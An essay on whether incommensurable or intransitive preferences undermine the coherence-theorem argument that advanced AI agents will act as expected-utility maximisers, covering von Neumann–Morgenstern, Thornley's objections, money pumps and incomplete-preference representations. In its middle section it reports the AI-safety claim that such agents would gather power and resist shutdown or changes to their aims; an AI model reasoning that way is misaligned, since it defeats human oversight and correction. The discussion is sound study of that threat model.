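# Do incommensurable or intransitive reasons defeat the coherence theorems for AI agents?

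## The question, the terms and the expected-utility theorem

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and desires. Its standard doctrine is that an agent facing uncertainty should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Some writers on AI safety predict that a sufficiently capable AI agent will choose as an expected-utility maximiser does. They cite results known as coherence theorems, which they take to show that an agent whose choices do not fit this pattern will sometimes follow a plan that it ranks below another available plan. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent would not do that.

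Philosophers of practical reason, the capacity to decide by reflection what to do, have described features of reasons that fit this picture badly. Some pairs of options seem incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Some reasons seem to produce circular rankings of options. Others seem to take priority over competing reasons without being weighed against them. It is unclear how much these features matter for a prediction about machines, and much of the difficulty lies in getting from claims about reasons to claims about what an AI agent prefers.

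Suppose a software agent awards grants for a small-town foundation. Option A is $10,000 to restore the public library, and option B is $10,000 for equipment at the clinic. A plus sign adds $500 and a minus sign removes $500, so A+ is a library grant of $10,500 and B− is a clinic grant of $9,500. The agent prefers more money to less for a given purpose, so it prefers A+ to A and A to A−. The open question is what it prefers between the library and the clinic.

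### Preferences, gaps and reasons

The basic notion is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent holds X to be at least as preferable as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the other relations in terms of it. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) when both hold, and has a preferential gap between them (X ‖ Y) when neither holds.

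A single choice can't show whether an agent is indifferent or has a gap, since in either state it might toss a coin. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better. If the grant agent is indifferent between A and B, it will strictly prefer A+, which is A with another $500 for the library, to B. If it has a gap between A and B, it may still have no preference between A+ and B. Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of the standard axioms based on exploitation, accepts that some test like this is needed. Without one, every indifference of an agent with no gaps could be replaced with a gap without making the agent easier to exploit, and the distinction would make no difference. He therefore stipulates that at least some small worsening of one of the options leaves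 a gap in place.

Many economists identify preference with choice, or with a disposition to choose, which can make gaps look impossible because the agent always ends up doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may well lack a judgement about libraries and clinics. But gaps seem possible even on the economists' view, because an agent that always takes A+ over A, but varies in its choices both between A and B and between A+ and B, is not choosing as an indifferent agent would. Kangyu Wang, in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), still doubts that behaviour alone can settle the matter, since an agent that is merely uncertain might choose in a similar way.

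A reason for action, unlike a preference, is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. If the clinic's only X-ray machine has broken, that counts in favour of B. Realists about reasons hold that it does so whatever anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes internalists as holding that a reason must connect with something the agent is already motivated to pursue. Even for an internalist, reasons and preferences can conflict, because an agent can misjudge what would serve its own ends and so prefer the option it has less reason to take.

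"Incommensurable" describes a pair of options, and "preferential gap" describes the state of an agent. Writers often conflate the two. Wang defines two options as incommensurable when neither is "better than or preferred to" the other and they are not equal, and concludes that such options violate the axiom of completeness. But in the theorem at issue here, completeness is an axiom about preferences. The library and the clinic could be incommensurable in value even if the foundation's software ranks every pair of grants because an engineer entered an exchange rate. An agent might also have a preferential gap between two options when one is plainly better.

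### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expression pX + (1−p)Y stands for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise; a certain outcome is a lottery in which one probability is 1. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked which preferences over lotteries one can describe as maximising expected utility. Modern statements of their answer use four axioms, here in the form that Thornley gives, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

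- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z.
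- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

Under Independence, an agent that prefers A+ to A must also prefer a coin toss between A+ and nothing to a coin toss between A and nothing, because the two tosses differ only in the library grant. Continuity is stranger, because it requires the agent to accept some risk of the worst outcome for any improvement, however small, provided the risk is tiny enough. Many people say they would never risk death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

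Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

with the sum running over the outcomes o of the lottery. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. The usual statement assumes finitely many outcomes, and assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery to which it reduces. The mathematics is not in doubt: Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in the Lean 4 theorem prover, so that a computer could check both the existence of the function and its uniqueness.

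The numbers come from points of indifference, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. Let N be the outcome in which the foundation gives nothing, and suppose for the moment that the agent has complete preferences and ranks B above A above N. Set u(N) = 0 and u(B) = 1. Now offer it a choice between the library grant for certain and a lottery with probability p of the clinic grant and probability 1−p of nothing. When p is close to 1 it takes the lottery, and when p is close to 0 it takes the library. Given the axioms, there is exactly one value of p at which it is indifferent. Suppose that value is 0.75. Then

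u(A) = 0.75 · u(B) + 0.25 · u(N) = 0.75.

The number also constrains the agent's other choices. A 70% chance of the library grant has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and a 50% chance of the clinic grant has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent must prefer the first. The choice of scale makes no difference. For example, multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives N, A and B the values 1, 4 and 5 but leaves every comparison of lotteries unchanged.

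Suppose instead that the agent has a gap between A and B, though it prefers either to N. Under the same procedure, it prefers the certain library grant at low values of p. Past some value, say 0.6, it stops preferring the library. But it never becomes indifferent, since the gap remains even at p = 1, when the clinic grant is certain. A therefore gets no number on the scale from N to B. The textbook proof needs completeness even earlier. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* begins the construction by using the axiom to pick out a best and a worst prize.

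Results of this kind are representation theorems. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes their general form, in which behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective rationalises it, and proposes using them to evaluate AI models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can treat either utilities or preferences as basic and derive the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences, so an agent can be an expected-utility maximiser in their sense without storing a utility function.

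Because the theorem is an "if and only if", an agent that violates even one axiom has no such representation, so a single preferential gap is enough to rule one out. But the theorem does not imply that violating an axiom makes the agent worse off, or that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), which develops a theory without completeness, quotes Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

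### The coherence argument

To get from the theorem to a prediction about AI, one needs a reason to think that violating the axioms is costly. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered one in 2007, claiming to derive expected utility from the mere absence of exploitable weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a widely read later version. Thornley reconstructs the reasoning in roughly these steps:

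1. There are coherence theorems, according to which an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A dominated strategy is a plan that the agent ranks below another plan available to it. The grant agent follows one if its trades leave the library with A− when it could have kept A. Premise 1 is disputed. Thornley denies that any such theorem exists, and Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

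The argument appeals to people worried about AI because it requires no knowledge of how a future system will work inside. Yudkowsky argues that if observers could not catch a very capable machine defeating its own purposes, it would by default look to them like something with probabilities and a utility function. Writers in this tradition usually add that such an agent would probably pursue goals in a recognisable way, gather resources and power, and resist attempts to switch it off or change its aims. For example, an agent that maximises the expected number of restored libraries has a reason to resist being shut down, because it would then restore fewer of them. Thornley judges that the argument thus became a moderately important part of the case that advanced AI might be catastrophic.

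The conclusion in step 3 is weaker than it looks, even if both premises are true. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) discusses Rohin Shah's point that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, since the function might rank that history highest. A robot that twitches on the floor could be perfectly maximising twitching. So an agent doesn't necessarily seek power just because its behaviour can be described as maximising utility. Grace still thinks that agents will usually look more goal-directed as they become more coherent, because they stop working against themselves, and because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money or clicks.

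Premise 2 also needs a mechanism, because an agent's preferences won't necessarily change just because they could lead to a loss. Grace suggests that, without outside intervention, they will change only if the agent can detect the problem, faces a realistic chance of loss large enough to matter to it, is moved by that prospect to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. She concludes that agents with preferences face some pressure towards coherence, but that for all anyone knows it is often too weak to be relevant. Developers could also apply pressure, but presumably towards the preferences they want, which would make the agent coherent only to the extent that those preferences are coherent.

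### What it would mean to undermine the argument

Someone who thinks that incommensurable values undermine the coherence argument may be making one of three claims. The normative claim is that the axioms are not requirements of rationality, so an agent can violate one without any fault in its reasoning. The predictive claim is that advanced AI will violate them. The engineering claim is that people can build agents that violate an axiom and still work. These claims are easy to confuse, but they are independent. Completeness might be optional for rational agents even if every commercially trained system satisfies it, or it might be a requirement of rationality that most machines violate.

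Thornley notes that the confusion has a history in arguments that use money pumps, which are sequences of trades that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers typically conclude from these arguments that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while AI safety writers conclude that advanced agents will satisfy it. These conclusions require different standards of proof. Gustafsson assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, and he says explicitly that it doesn't matter how unlikely the situation is. That may be a reasonable assumption for a claim about rationality, but it isn't enough for a forecast, because whether an agent changes its preferences under the threat of exploitation depends a good deal on whether it ever faces that threat.

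None of these claims follows from the incommensurability of values alone. The normative claim needs a premise that links preferences to reasons: when neither option is better and they are not equally good, a rational agent may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. This seems plausible, because if the reasons for the library and the clinic leave the matter open, it is hard to see what mistake a trustee makes by having neither attitude. Gustafsson would reply that the mistake shows up later, in a series of choices that ends at A−, so the premise has to survive the money-pump argument for completeness. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), think it does, and that rational agents need not be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

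Other arguments for the normative claim do not rely on claims about value. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require the agent to have a judgement in the first place. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, add the condition that it should be possible to fill in the missing preferences without violating any other requirement, transitivity in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on practical reason describes a more radical group, which denies that there are any requirements of pure coherence and holds that what looks like one is a side effect of responding correctly to reasons.

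The predictive claim needs an empirical premise, that the preferences of advanced AI will have gaps where values are incommensurable and will keep them. The linking premise above permits such gaps but does not require them, since a trustee who simply comes to prefer the library makes no mistake either. It is also unclear whether machines respond to reasons at all, which is why Wang thinks it doubtful that theories of practical reason can be applied directly to AI systems.

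Wang's account of current practice counts against the empirical premise, at least for systems that engineers design as optimisers. The planning module of a self-driving car typically scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and takes the path with the best score. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement. Such a planner has no gaps, even if safety and comfort are incommensurable. Wang allows that this argument may not apply directly to large language models. But developers use human judgements to align AI systems, and according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), those who collect these judgements generally force people to state a preference between the alternatives and do not let them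 answer that the two are incomparable. A person with a gap between A and B who picks A to get on with the task produces the same record as a person who prefers A, so even if values are incommensurable, much of the evidence for this is lost before training begins.

The engineering claim is missing the premise that some decision rule lets an agent with gaps act competently, and that there is a method for building or training an agent to follow it. The claim doesn't strictly require values to be incommensurable, since a designer might want gaps for safety alone. But incommensurability gives designers a motive to want gaps, because an agent that trades off the library against the clinic at a precise rate misrepresents people who have no such rate.

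Wang sketches a possible design in which the agent contains several reward models with slightly different weights and has a preference only when all of them rank the options the same way. Suppose a dollar for the clinic is worth 1.1 dollars for the library in one model and 0.9 in another. The two models rank A and B in opposite orders, and still do when the library grant rises to $10,500, so the agent has a gap that the extra $500 does not close. Both models rank a $12,000 library grant above B, which closes the gap. Wang presents the design only as a concept and has not tested whether it is technically feasible. Even a successful test would leave the forecast open, because other developers could still train agents on a single score.

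## Find out what each coherence theorem assumes

The first premise of the coherence argument is a mathematical claim, so one can check it against the theorems. People who make the argument usually have in mind other theorems besides von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Yudkowsky cites Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as the professional versions of his informal demonstrations. Other writers cite Savage's theorem or the Dutch book theorems, and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem belongs to the same family. To support the premise, a theorem must start with an agent whose preferences may be incomplete or intransitive and show that this agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A theorem that assumes completeness doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

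### The theorems and their premises

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities of outcomes as given, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from preferences over acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If an agent would rather bet on a bad flu season than on a mild one for the same prize, it treats the bad season as more likely. Savage constructs a unique probability function, along with a utility function, from enough preferences of this kind. The method requires the agent to compare every such pair of bets, and Savage's first axiom is that preferences over acts are complete and transitive. As Cristhiano Duarte recounts in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, several later authors tried to simplify the derivation, which is convoluted and needs a rich stock of acts and states. The most popular alternative, by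 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, adds a roulette wheel with known probabilities but still assumes completeness and transitivity.

The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem concerns preferences over propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself will do. It yields a probability function and a desirability function, where a proposition's desirability is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true. One of its axioms is that if two incompatible propositions differ in desirability, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks between them. The theorem again assumes a complete and transitive ranking, and it does not involve dominated strategies.

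Dutch book theorems do involve a loss, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee one. Suppose the grant agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that the clinic's new wing will open by June and a credence of 0.5 that it won't. It will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the wing opens and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. It has spent $110 and will receive $100 whatever happens. Someone can do this to an agent if and only if its credences violate the probability axioms, and a companion theorem covers agents that revise their credences in the wrong way when they learn something. Thornley points out that these results constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. An agent whose credences satisfy the axioms can still have a gap between the library and the clinic. If anything, the setup assumes some completeness, since the agent must be willing to exchange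 any ticket for cash at the price its credence fixes. Duarte rejects sure loss as a criterion of rationality and remarks that it already involves a certain idea of commensurability.

Cox's theorem is also about belief, and doesn't involve preferences or strategies. Richard Cox assumed that a real number can measure how plausible a proposition is, and that the plausibilities of negations and conjunctions depend in a regular way on those of simpler propositions. He concluded that any such measure can be rescaled into a probability. Because any two real numbers can be compared, his first assumption builds in a kind of completeness for beliefs.

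The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is the best candidate. It concerns policies, which are plans for what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some state of the world and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

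Suppose there are two states, a mild winter and a hard one, and write each policy's utilities in the two states as a pair. Funding the library is worth (8, 2), funding the clinic is worth (2, 8), and splitting the money is worth (4, 4). A coin toss between the first two policies has an expected utility of 5 in either state, so it dominates the split. The split is also not the best policy at any probability. If p is the probability of a mild winter, the library is worth 2 + 6p and the clinic 8 − 6p, so at least one of them is always worth 5 or more, which is more than the split. If the split were worth (6, 6), nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best policy at p = 0.5. The general proof represents policies as points in space. A plane separates the available points from all those that would dominate the chosen one, and the slope of the plane gives the probabilities.

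The theorem therefore derives probabilities from only the avoidance of dominated policies, but the numbers in the brackets are already utilities. Thornley explains that the proof stops there for an agent with gaps in its preferences. Without completeness there is no real-valued utility function, so there are no points to plot, no plane and no probability distribution. This theorem, like Savage's and that of Bolker and Jeffrey, assumes completeness and transitivity rather than proving them.

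### Thornley's objection and the replies

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley goes through this list and concludes that nobody has proved what premise 1 asserts. He also argues that Omohundro, in his derivation, overlooked completeness, and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity and assumed that a transitive ranking must rank everything. Omohundro also ignored continuity, and his argument about risk is a simplified version of one by the economist Jerry Green, who had assumed every axiom except Independence. Money-pump arguments might still show that agents will satisfy the axioms, but Thornley insists that they are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how an agent behaves over a series of choices. He seems to be right about the content of the theorems, and nobody replying under his essay cites one that he missed.

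Some of the replies dispute what counts as a coherence theorem. One commenter objected that the theorems Thornley cites are real and plainly concern coherence, and proposed a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that any agent following certain principles will have a certain property. Such a theorem is useful because someone who accepts the principles must accept the property, and someone who finds the property too strong must give up a principle. On this view, Thornley's title is like saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold.

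The looser definition is reasonable, and it describes what the theorems do for anyone who already accepts the axioms. If the foundation has decided that its software should rank every pair of grants and satisfy the other three axioms, then a single utility function must govern all the software's choices under risk. But this gives no reason to expect an agent to have complete preferences, and the prediction about AI needs such a reason. Thornley therefore grants that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a coherence theorem in the looser sense, but maintains that premise 1 is still false.

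The commenter also suspected a straw man, since an extremely powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one situation that will never come up. No utility function would strictly represent its preferences, but that would not reassure anyone. Thornley replied that he is targeting the weak claim that every agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser pursues a dominated strategy in at least some situation. The objection that such situations may never arise is a separate one. Elsewhere he agreed that an agent with a single gap may be very close to a maximiser, but added that agents can have any number of gaps, and that those with many may behave quite differently. He also allowed that someone trying to build the most powerful agent possible could well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He mainly disputes the idea that the theorems make a capable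 agent likely to become an expected-utility maximiser if it does not start as one.

A bolder reply tries to use money pumps to prove completeness and transitivity, since the complete class theorem doesn't prove them. Suppose an agent prefers the library to the clinic, the clinic to a playground, and the playground to the library. A trader who charges a penny a swap can lead it from the playground to the clinic, then to the library, and back to the playground, leaving it three pennies poorer. The argument for completeness assumes that an agent with no preference between incomparable options won't object to swapping them, so the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. If this rules out intransitive and incomplete preferences, the complete class theorem can then be applied to the remaining agents.

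Thornley answers that the penny pump establishes only acyclicity, meaning that the agent has no preference cycles. Transitivity is a stronger condition. An agent may prefer the library to the clinic and the clinic to the playground, yet have no strict preference between the library and the playground. These preferences contain no cycle, but they violate transitivity.

Another commenter then found a way to exploit some of these agents. If the agent is indifferent between the library and the playground, the trader can charge it $1 to move from the playground to the clinic and $1 to move from the clinic to the library, then pay it $1 to return to the playground. The agent accepts the last offer because the extra dollar breaks the tie, and it ends up back at the playground with a dollar less. Thornley conceded this case but held that the pump fails if the agent has a gap between the library and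 the playground, since an extra dollar may not be enough to make it prefer the playground.

That agent can be money-pumped too, but only if it doesn't know which trades are coming. Offered the library or the playground, it may take the playground, then pay a penny to swap it for the clinic and another to swap the clinic for the library, which it could have had for free. An agent that knows about the later trades will take the library at the start. When discussing this case, Thornley admitted that he had become less convinced that we should assume such foreknowledge when predicting what advanced AI will do. He also admitted that there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

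On completeness, he answers that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down. That policy needs a separate test. In any case, the bolder reply isn't yet a theorem. It depends on what an agent does when it has no preference and on how far ahead it can see, which someone would have to establish.

### The triviality objection

Shah's observation that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function creates a different problem. Such a function is easy to construct. For any agent that runs a fixed program, we can define a utility function over whole histories that awards one point each time the agent follows its program. The agent then gets the maximum score in every circumstance. The agent that loses three pennies going round in a circle scores three points for its three swaps. The construction also covers an agent with preferential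 gaps, however it settles its choices. If it tosses coins, the function can award the point for either result.

The construction works because the theorems don't limit what counts as an outcome. Having the playground before a trip round the circle and having it afterwards can be two different outcomes, and an agent that likes going round in circles has lost nothing it values. We can say the agent has lost something only if we assume that it cares about the grant and the pennies but not about the route.

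If outcomes are whole histories, every agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, so the coherence argument's conclusion is true but trivial. If outcomes are restricted to things such as grants and money, the conclusion would be informative. But then an agent with gaps is not a maximiser, and Thornley finds premise 1 unproved.

In a later exchange about Shah's argument, one critic called it wildly misleading to say that all behaviour maximises something. The critic argued that the theorems derive a notion of utility from a notion of resources, and that their results are trivial only when the notion of resources is trivial. Limited resources are everywhere, the critic said. Even a bacterium searching for food has to use them efficiently, and the theorems may yield falsifiable predictions about it. Shah mostly agreed. He was objecting to the abstract argument that a system is dangerous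 just because it is intelligent or coherent. Someone who applies a coherence theorem to a real AI therefore has to specify what the AI treats as a resource, and needs some evidence that it doesn't care how the resource is used. This is fairly easy for the grant agent but harder for a language model that answers questions, since it isn't obvious what its answers use up.

### What survives without each axiom

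An agent that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can still have structured preferences. Mathematicians and economists have worked out what structure remains, which helps us judge how far such an agent is from a maximiser.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. His example was someone who prefers cocoa to a 75–25 lottery of coffee and tea, has the opposite preference when the odds are 25–75, and is unwilling to fix the break-even point any more precisely. Aumann showed that a utility function can still represent such a person in one direction: if X ≻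 Y, then EU(X) > EU(Y). The converse fails because the function also orders pairs that the person doesn't rank. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated and required either a stronger continuity assumption or an ordering defined by finitely many linear functions.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found a two-way version in 2004. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state it for lotteries over a compact set of outcomes, which includes any finite set. Preferences satisfy transitivity, Independence and a form of continuity, and hold everything to be at least as preferable as itself, if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

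X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every u in U.

Hara and colleagues suggest thinking of the agent as several rational selves, each an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, who must agree before the agent has a preference. Wang's design with several reward models applies this idea directly. If two models value a clinic dollar at 1.1 and 0.9 library dollars, as before, then a chance p of the $10,000 clinic grant is worth 11,000p library dollars to the first and 9,000p to the second. Both models rank the $10,000 library grant above that chance when p is below 10/11 (about 0.91). Above that they disagree and the agent has a gap, although its preferences under risk are still quite orderly.

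Continuity here requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as preferred as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the limits. When preferences are incomplete, this is not equivalent to the form of continuity in the original list, which an agent represented by a set of utility functions can violate. McCarthy and colleagues show that a related condition, mixture continuity, guarantees a set of utility functions when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, as it does with finitely many outcomes, but not when the dimension is uncountable. When probabilities are subjective, as in Savage's theory, incompleteness can also come from unsettled beliefs. Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents such an agent by a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a utility function.

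An agent that violates only continuity has a vector of utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered such a theory, and Melvin Hausner worked it out in 1954, building on earlier work with James Wendel, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a version in which preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and Independence if and only if one can assign each lottery a list of d expected utilities and compare the lists lexicographically. The first entry decides unless it is tied, in which case the second decides, and so on. Suppose the grant agent puts keeping the clinic open first and money for the library second. It will prefer a 51% chance of keeping the clinic open to a 50% chance, whatever the library gets in either case. When continuity also holds, d is 1 and the result is von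 Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One can also drop both completeness and continuity. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) treats sets and vectors of utilities as examples of a more general representation, whose values lie in a partially ordered vector space.

Intransitive preferences can be represented by sets of utility functions, which Hara and colleagues call coalitions. X ≽ Y holds when every coalition contains at least one function that gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. If the preferences are complete, the coalitions can be chosen so that any two share a function. If the preferences are also continuous and acyclic, the coalitions can be chosen so that they all share a single function, u*. A strict preference for X over Y then requires a coalition in which every function, including u*, gives X more expected utility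 than Y.

Thornley's distinction between acyclicity and transitivity matters much more for an agent with gaps in its preferences than for one with complete preferences. Suppose an agent has complete preferences that satisfy Independence and continuity. If those preferences are acyclic, even if not transitive, there is a single expected-utility function u* that never contradicts the agent's strict preferences. The agent may still not be an expected-utility maximiser, because it can be indifferent between lotteries that u* ranks, but an observer would find the difference hard to see. Thornley's case therefore depends mostly on completeness.

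Economists have paid most attention to Independence, largely because people violate it in experiments. If an agent satisfies only the other three axioms, and continuity takes the limit form above, we can still assign each lottery a number so that preferred lotteries get higher numbers. But a lottery's number need not be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers.

| Axiom dropped | Representation lost | Representation left |
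|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One utility function that settles every comparison | A set of utility functions, with X ≽ Y when all of them rank X at least as high as Y |
| Continuity | One real number for each outcome | A vector of utilities for each outcome, with lexicographic comparison of expected values |
| Transitivity | One utility function that determines both strict preference and indifference | Overlapping coalitions of utility functions, with one function common to all of them if preferences are acyclic |
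| Independence | The value of a lottery as the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes | One number for each lottery, which need not be such an average |

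## Test whether two options are incommensurable

Thornley distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference by slightly improving one option. This test comes from the small improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 as an objection to completeness and Joseph Raz turned into an argument about value in 1985. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, who think the argument fails, quote a well-known version by Ruth Chang in *The case for comparability* (2022). A career as a clarinettist seems neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. Adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary improves that career but hardly seems to make it better than the legal one. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra ten dollars would have made the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's.

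### The derivation

Suppose the foundation's trustees are asking which grant is better, and they make three judgements:

- Neither A (the library grant) nor B (the clinic grant) is better than the other.
- A+, which gives the library another $500, is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.

Now assume that A and B are equally good. A+ is better than A, and A is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A+ is at least as good as B. The trustees say that A+ isn't better than B, so B must also be at least as good as A+. But A is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A is at least as good as A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is better than A. So A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable. The same proof works for an agent's preferences if we replace "better than" with ≻ and "at least as good as" with ≽.

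If even one improvement to A fails to make it better than B, the two are not equally good, because any improvement would break a tie. But if the extra $500 does make A+ better than B, the grants may still be incommensurable, because an extra $50 might not have made A better. Someone who tested Wang's two reward models with only an extra $2,000 for the library would have missed their gap.

Few people would deny that A+ is better than A. This judgement rests on Strong Pareto, the principle that something better in one respect and at least as good in all others is better overall. Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle against recent counterexamples in *Dimensions of value*. The judgement could still be false if the library had no use for another $500, so the improvement has to matter.

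The claim that neither A nor B is better is easier to doubt. One grant may be better even if the trustees can't tell which, and they usually judge that A+ isn't better than B because they have the same difficulty comparing those two.

People also use "equally good" loosely. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one more class as a teaching assistant would have broken the tie. Dorr and colleagues suggest that the test may rely on this looseness. When the trustees compare A with B, they may be sorting grants into broad classes and putting A and B in the same one. When they compare A+ with A, they start to consider differences of $500, which the broad classes ignored. Each judgement is then true by some standard, but no single standard makes them all true. A tester can guard against this by telling the trustees from the start that $500 matters.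 If they still don't think A+ is better than B, loose talk is a less likely explanation.

One could also give up transitivity. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh shows that if completeness holds, the trustees' judgements violate transitivity. A and B must be equally good, because neither is better. A+ is not better than B, so either the two are equally good or B is better. If they are equally good, transitivity implies that A is at least as good as A+, which is false. If B is better than A+, transitivity implies that B is better than A, which the trustees deny. Raleigh concludes that the test counts against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity instead. Which axiom fails matters less for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because an agent whose preferences match the trustees' three judgements breaks one or the other and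 so has no utility function of the required kind.

### Four explanations of a positive result

Suppose the trustees stand by all three judgements. Raz would take the judgements at face value and call the grants incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists his sense of the word among several rival ones. If he is right about the grants, the relation "at least as good as" is incomplete, because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other.

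Chang (1997) uses different terms in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*. She calls items incommensurable when no common scale of units can measure them precisely, and incomparable when they can't be compared at all. She argues that things that bear value are never incomparable, and that those that seem so are often "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

The usual argument for parity starts from a clear case, such as a $10,000 library grant being better than a $50 clinic grant. If the clinic grant then rises a little at a time, it seems implausible that one small increase could make the two grants incomparable, so they should still be comparable when the clinic grant reaches $10,000. If the small improvement test rules out better, worse and equally good at that point, the grants must compare in a fourth way, which is parity. The weak point is the claim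 about small increases, since similar reasoning would show that losing one hair at a time never makes anyone bald.

Two options that are on a par still violate the theorem's completeness axiom, because the axiom requires at least one of them to be at least as good as the other, and neither is. Chang wants a fourth relation because she thinks a choice is justified only if the alternatives are comparable, so widespread incomparability would leave people unable to justify much of what they do.

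This worry may be exaggerated. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that the small improvement argument is one of three similar arguments, each of which would show that a preference or value relation is incomplete. They work out exactly which rationality conditions these arguments need to reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the relation is complete. The grants example helps show why this is plausible. If the relation is incomplete, trustees choosing among A, A+ and B can rule out A, because A+ is better, and can choose either A+ or B, because no available option is better than either. If the relation is complete, their three judgements violate transitivity, as Raleigh's reversed argument shows.

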